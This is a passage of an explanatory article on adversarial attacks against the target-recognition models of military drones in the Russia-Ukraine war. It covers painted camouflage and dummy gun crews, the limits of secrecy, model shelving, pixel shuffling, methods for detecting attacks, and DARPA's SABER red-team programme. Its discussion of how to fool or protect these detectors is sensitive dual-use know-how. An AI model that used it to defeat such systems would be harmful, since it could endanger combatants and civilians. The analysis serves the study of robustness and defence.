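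The owner may be able to avoid that cycle without waiting for thousands of photographs. It can draw random stripes, swirls and blotches on the truck pictures it already has, then train on the original and altered pictures together. A model trained this way would rely less on paint and more on shape. Newdick raises the possibility of teaching the drone to hunt for the patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Both remedies bring back the danger to civilians. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, and military and civilian traffic share the roads that Hornets patrol.

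It is not publicly known whether Ukraine has done any of this. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics. Adapting could mean retraining, different cameras or new instructions for operators. Brave1 also has an interest in appearing to keep up.

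None of these reports identifies a striped truck that a drone hit, or one that a drone demonstrably failed to recognise. Strike videos continue to appear, but they seldom provide such evidence. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian drone strikes cab of Russian lorry in occupied territories*, from September 2026, describes dashcam footage from the vehicle behind, which shows a first-person-view drone hitting a truck's cab. The report doesn't mention special paint or whether software guided the drone.

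### Plastic around the propane tanks

The recovered code listed propane tanks among the Russian model's targets, so the defenders of Zaporizhzhia knew more about that model than Russia is known to have learned about the Hornet's. The city now has plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around its tanks and about 240 miles (386 kilometres) of anti-drone netting, according to Tom's Hardware. The code would be a sensible reason to choose the sheeting, but no report gives it as the reason.

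The sheeting may work by breaking up a tank's rounded outline with edges and flat surfaces, which again makes the tank look unfamiliar. It may also block the view. Blocking is more dependable because a model can't recognise a tank that isn't in the picture, but a tank covered from one side may be exposed from another. Nothing suggests that anyone used a model to calculate the sheeting's angles.

The defenders can observe the outcome more easily than a truck crew can, because the tanks stay in one place and a fixed camera can film every approach. The drone of 6 July was also programmed to fly to one particular gas station, so a drone that reaches such a station is very probably searching for a target, and its last turn would show which target it had selected.

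The July strike also shows how easily the defenders could draw the wrong conclusion about the sheeting. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and never reached the tanks. If sheeting had already stood around them, the tanks would have survived anyway, and the defenders might have credited the plastic. The netting makes the sheeting's effect harder to judge, since it can stop a drone that has recognised its target. Even if the sheeting hides a tank, the armed drone may target another object on its list or crash among people nearby, so counting undamaged tanks would overstate how much the sheeting protects the city.

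### Dummy gun crews

In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* relayed a Moscow Times report of fake firing positions beside Russian supply roads. Photographs show pickup trucks with uniformed, helmeted mannequins next to mock machine guns, imitating the mobile crews that Russia uses to shoot down drones. A Ukrainian monitoring channel also reported mannequins in small roadside shelters and dugouts.

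A decoy has to look familiar to the model, whereas the striped paint is meant to make a truck look unfamiliar. Russia can copy its own gun crews closely without any optimisation or knowledge of Ukraine's software. But the decoys can only fool the model if its target list includes gun crews or pickup trucks, and no report establishes that it does. A cold mannequin would also look wrong to a thermal camera, especially at night.

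UNN's evidence that the dummies are meant to fool AI is weak. It infers that the positions are "likely" meant for drones with machine vision from Russian bloggers' reports that Ukraine is using a version called the Hornet-2. The dummies could just as well be meant to fool human pilots, who might waste a drone on them or avoid a road that seems defended.

A wrecked dummy is a success if Russia wants the dummies to draw fire, but a failure if it wants them to scare pilots away. In the second case, success would mean intact dummies and fewer attacks along that stretch of road, but the same would happen if no drones flew there that week. UNN says there is no reliable data on the tactic's effect. To collect any, Russia would have to decide beforehand which result it wanted and leave some comparable stretches of road without dummies.

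## How far secrecy protects a fielded model

Brave1 declined to say how Ukraine is adapting to Russian camouflage, and most owners are just as reluctant to discuss their models. Researchers disagree about how much this secrecy protects the models.

### The dispute over knowledge

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, partly because the attacker needs to know a great deal about the model. The attacker also has to deliver the perturbation physically, often at a distance where it can't work.

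They add that cruder methods often take fewer resources and work better. In a test on recorded Mandarin speech, a system identified the speaker correctly 82 percent of the time on average. A published adversarial attack lowered this to 70 percent, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The adversarial attack was at a disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification.

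Researchers who study transfer reply that withholding weights and queries is not enough. Li and colleagues defeated Clarifai's face recognition with pictures they made without access to either. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, applies the same argument to NATO. He says transfer lets an attacker approximate a white-box attack, and that military systems will face opponents with the time and ability to build one. His essay reports no experiment of its own.

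RAND's own test on small photographs partly supports the researchers who study transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues judge that even the attacker without inside knowledge did enough damage to disrupt operations. They acknowledge in a note that revealing details of the model gave the attacker only a minor advantage.

The Jeep trial is better evidence for RAND's conclusion. The attacker had the detectors' weights, yet the printed patterns had no effect once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres). But that limit had nothing to do with secrecy, so it isn't evidence that hiding a model works.

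### Kerckhoffs's principle and a drone lost every day

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communications, set out a rule for designing ciphers. According to a translation in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a system should not depend on secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". Designers therefore assume that the enemy has the cipher machine and rely on a secret key that users can change often. Dark Reading's *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* explains that an enemy who obtains the design without the key still can't read the messages.

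It is realistic to assume that the enemy will obtain the system if it is a drone. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, or about 110 a day. If Russia recovered readable storage from one in 1,000, it would wait about nine days on average for the first and have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting none in three months. A model that stays on a server is safer, because the enemy would need a spy or a break-in to reach it.

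No detector described so far could be stolen "without causing trouble". A model's architecture is often public and its weights secret, but secret weights protect a model less than a secret key protects a cipher. A nearly correct key is useless against a good cipher, whereas a surrogate with different weights can be quite effective against a model. A clerk can also change a key in minutes, but changing the weights requires more training, and the retrained model may keep many of the old weaknesses.

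Secrecy can still delay an attacker. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* says that hiding a system's inner workings may improve security in the short term, but that only published designs can be trusted in the long run. A drone's model may have to last only until the next version, perhaps two or three months later, whereas a cipher may have to protect a message for decades. A measure that delays the enemy by six weeks could therefore be well worthwhile, depending on the burden it places on the owner.

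### Encrypting the storage

Encryption would have protected the files on the Zaporizhzhia modules only if the investigators could not also recover the key. A drone that decrypts its own model must carry the key at launch. If the key is in ordinary storage beside the model, an enemy who captures the drone gets both. The launch crew could instead load the key just before take-off into memory that loses its contents without power, so most crashes would erase it. But then a computer that restarted in flight could not reopen its model, and units near the front would have to receive and guard the keys.

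In RAND's test, hiding the weights, architecture and training data together preserved 10 points of the model's accuracy under attack. Encrypting a drone's storage might preserve less, because the enemy could still learn some of this information from other sources. But unlike most of the other measures, encryption doesn't make the model worse at recognising targets.

### Shelved models

Zhang and colleagues also tested what an owner could do after a theft. The owner splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. If it has good reason to think the enemy has stolen the fielded model's weights, it replaces that model with another. The enemy's white-box attack then becomes a transfer attack, which is normally weaker.

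The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under a no-box attack, a single model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy, while three models each trained on a third of it kept only 10 to 12 percent.

These figures give a rough idea of when shelving is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker has the fielded model's weights. The model trained on all the data then keeps an average accuracy of $18 - 10p$ percent. If the owner always replaced a stolen model in time, the shelved models would stay at about 11 percent. They would be better only if

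$$18 - 10p < 11, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.7$$

Zhang and colleagues likewise advise shelving only when a white-box attack is very likely. An owner that loses drones every day might meet that condition, but it would soon lose the replacements too. If the enemy recovered one readable wreck every nine days, it could have all three models in about four weeks.

The owner could avoid splitting the data by training every model on all of it, each from a different random start. Based on RAND's figures, this would probably add little protection, because the discarded model would give the attacker a surrogate with the same architecture and training data as the replacement. With such a surrogate, RAND's attacker cut accuracy to 10 percent, compared with 8 percent using the target model's own weights, a difference too small to be reliable.

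### Different models across a fleet

An owner can also field several models at once, so that the enemy doesn't know which one the next drone carries. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured the value of a similar secret, using nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, some ordinary and others hardened with a defence such as adversarial training. The attacker usually did best when the surrogate was of the same kind as the target, ordinary or hardened. The table gives the average error rates for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

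| Attacker's surrogate | Errors by ordinary targets | Errors by hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Fenaux and colleagues treated these numbers as payoffs in a game. If the owner announces that it uses only hardened models, the attacker picks a hardened surrogate and causes a 36.41 percent error rate. If the owner instead randomly uses an ordinary model 21.5 percent of the time, the attacker can't match its surrogate to both kinds, and the highest error rate it can expect to cause is 36.07 percent. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy never lowered it by more than 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases it made no difference.

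Hardening helped far more. Even when the attacker knew which kind of model it faced, hardening cut the error rate by nearly 22 points, from 58.16 to 36.41 percent. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by about 4 points on ImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-10. These defences were tested against changes too faint to see, so their benefit against a painted truck could be quite different.

The game assumes a competent attacker. One that wrongly chose an ordinary surrogate would have raised the error rate of hardened models only to 30.01 percent, from 28.34 percent without an attack. Concealment therefore helps more against an enemy that guesses badly, but an owner can't count on facing one. The experiment tested only the value of hiding whether the model was hardened. The surrogates and targets were trained on the same public datasets, so the results don't show what an owner gains by hiding its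 training pictures or its camera.

A mixed fleet fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than a single secret model. The owner could publish the proportions and lose nothing in the game, as long as the enemy couldn't tell which model each drone carried. One captured drone wouldn't reveal which model the next one carried. But an enemy that captured every version could look for one disguise that fooled them all. The owner would also have to train, test and update each version. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing different kinds of defence would help much more than mixing hardened and ordinary models, but they did not test this.

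### Secret preprocessing

An owner can alter each frame in a secret way before the model processes it. Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme version, shuffling the pixels. The model can still learn to recognise objects if the owner shuffles every training picture and every new frame in the same fixed way. The attacker's surrogate has learned from ordinary pictures, so its perturbations rely on certain pixels being next to each other, and the shuffle separates those pixels before they reach the target model. The attacker can't guess the shuffle, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{2640}$ possible arrangements.

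Zhang and colleagues say shuffling the pixels made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but they give no figure for the improvement. Shuffling also reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent. It isn't clear whether this means 20 percentage points, from 73 to 53 percent, or a fifth, to about 58 percent, but either is a heavy loss. Accuracy falls because image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling destroys.

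The arrangement works like a cipher key, but a poor one, because every drone has to carry it and changing it means retraining the model. An attacker who recovered one readable wreck could learn the arrangement and then calculate gradients through the shuffle. The loss of accuracy might also be greater for a drone's detector than for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A truck normally keeps roughly the same shape as it crosses the picture, but shuffling scatters its pixels differently at every position, so the detector would have to learn each position separately.

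Some changes to how a model processes images do not have to be secret to work. For example, RAND advises analysing each frame at several sizes, and an attacker who knows the sizes still has to find a pattern that works at all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker extremely unlikely to find one, though they did not test this. Analysing each frame at several sizes also takes more computing time. A detector that managed 30 frames a second at one size could drop to about six at five sizes.

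A second type of sensor also helps, since a printed pattern that fools a camera wouldn't fool a radar. But the extra sensor adds weight and cost to a cheap drone, and the software has to combine the results well. Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote, citing the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly.

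### Concealing a reaction

An owner that notices a disguise and retrains its model can hide the retraining, so that the enemy keeps painting trucks in a pattern that no longer works. Hiding it is easy because new software doesn't change the outside of a drone.

The owner can't hide the burnt trucks from the attacker, but the attacker could still take months to notice that the model had been retrained. If the disguise had cut the hit rate from 50 to 35 percent, retraining might bring it back to 50. The attacker would need to compare about 170 engagements before the change with 170 after it to have a good chance of noticing. Until then, it might pass up better designs because it still trusted the old one.

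The owner could even spare some painted trucks deliberately to keep the enemy confident. This has a much bigger drawback, because every spared truck delivers its load. It might make sense for a few days before a major offensive, but hardly as a routine.

Secrecy about a weakness can also harm the owner's side. Pilots who know that the software tends to miss striped trucks can watch for those trucks themselves. If the owner tells only a few engineers, the pilots will keep relying on the software.

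### How an owner learns that its model is being fooled

An owner can conceal or correct only the failures it knows about. If a drone hits a decoy on camera, the video may show the mistake. But a detector that misses a truck returns the same empty list as it would for an empty road. Zhang and colleagues point out that this puts the owner at a disadvantage against attacks that hide objects.

They estimate that an owner needs days to weeks to develop a fix, then hours to install new software or weeks to train people in new methods. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck, on how often people check the model's work and on statistical alerts. They also expect an attack to work only once if the owner discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. How long a disguise lasts may therefore depend mostly on how long the owner takes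 to notice it.

Spot checks can be slow to reveal an attack. Suppose the model finds nothing in a large set of frames, one in 10,000 of those frames contains a disguised truck, and analysts review 1,000 of them a day. They would find one truck every ten days on average and need about seven weeks to find five. Even then, they might not suspect the paint, because the model also misses ordinary vehicles.

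The owner can speed this up by reviewing footage of places where radar, another drone or an intercepted message has already indicated a truck. It can also set an alert for a sudden fall in the number of trucks the model finds per hour of video. But the number also falls when the enemy drives less or switches its convoys to night driving, so people have to look at the footage to find out why.

None of this works for a drone that sends no video, unless the owner sends a second aircraft to film it. The second aircraft adds cost, and its radio signals might alert the enemy.

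### Why the owner's testers need full access

An owner can find weaknesses before the enemy does by attacking its own model, which ordinary testing doesn't do. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that validating a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is present.

Testing a model with only the knowledge the enemy is supposed to have can make it look safer than it is. The hardened CIFAR-10 models tested by Fenaux and colleagues misclassified 12.28 percent of clean images. The best attack added 4.61 percentage points to that error rate with ordinary surrogates and 17.19 points with a hardened surrogate. A test team that used only ordinary surrogates would have missed most of the added error that an enemy could cause if it guessed better or captured a drone.

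A failed attack is also more reassuring when the testers had full access to the model. This makes RAND's Jeep trial useful to owners, since a poor surrogate can't explain why the patterns failed at greater heights. The trial still doesn't prove that the detectors were safe, because the team tried only one attack method.

Tests with restricted access are useful for comparison with tests in which the testers have the weights. If testers do far more damage with the weights, the owner should spend heavily on protecting them. If the difference is small, the money would be better spent on hardening the model.

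SABER, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, could provide such a comparison. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), says that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. He plans to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems with physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. In one nine-month exercise, the team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle by degrading its perception. In another, it tries to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has four experiments.

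DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will cover white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Hidden-box access seems to correspond to a no-box attack. The red team will learn from each experiment but will not go back and forth with the team that operates the target. The programme does not include making the tested systems more robust, though the red team will share its findings with the systems' operators.

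Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 12, $P$ is 0.6. The goal is to raise $R$ by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

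The red team could reach that goal without doing any more damage. If $P$, $T$ and $C$ all start at 0.9 with equal weights, cutting time and cost by about 43 percent each is enough. Readers could therefore learn little from a published value of $R$ about how well secrecy protects a model unless DARPA also gave $P$ for each level of access.

No results from the exercises appear to be public. Most recently, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced on 4 May a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Kitware says it will also develop techniques to protect against attacks, which seems to conflict with DARPA's statement that it is not interested in defence under SABER.

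SABER is scheduled to run for 24 months, and according to AFCEA, the first four are for planning. If the 24 months began with Kitware's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about September 2026 to May 2027, followed by the drone exercise. The programme is classified Secret, and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the comparison between levels of access may never become public.
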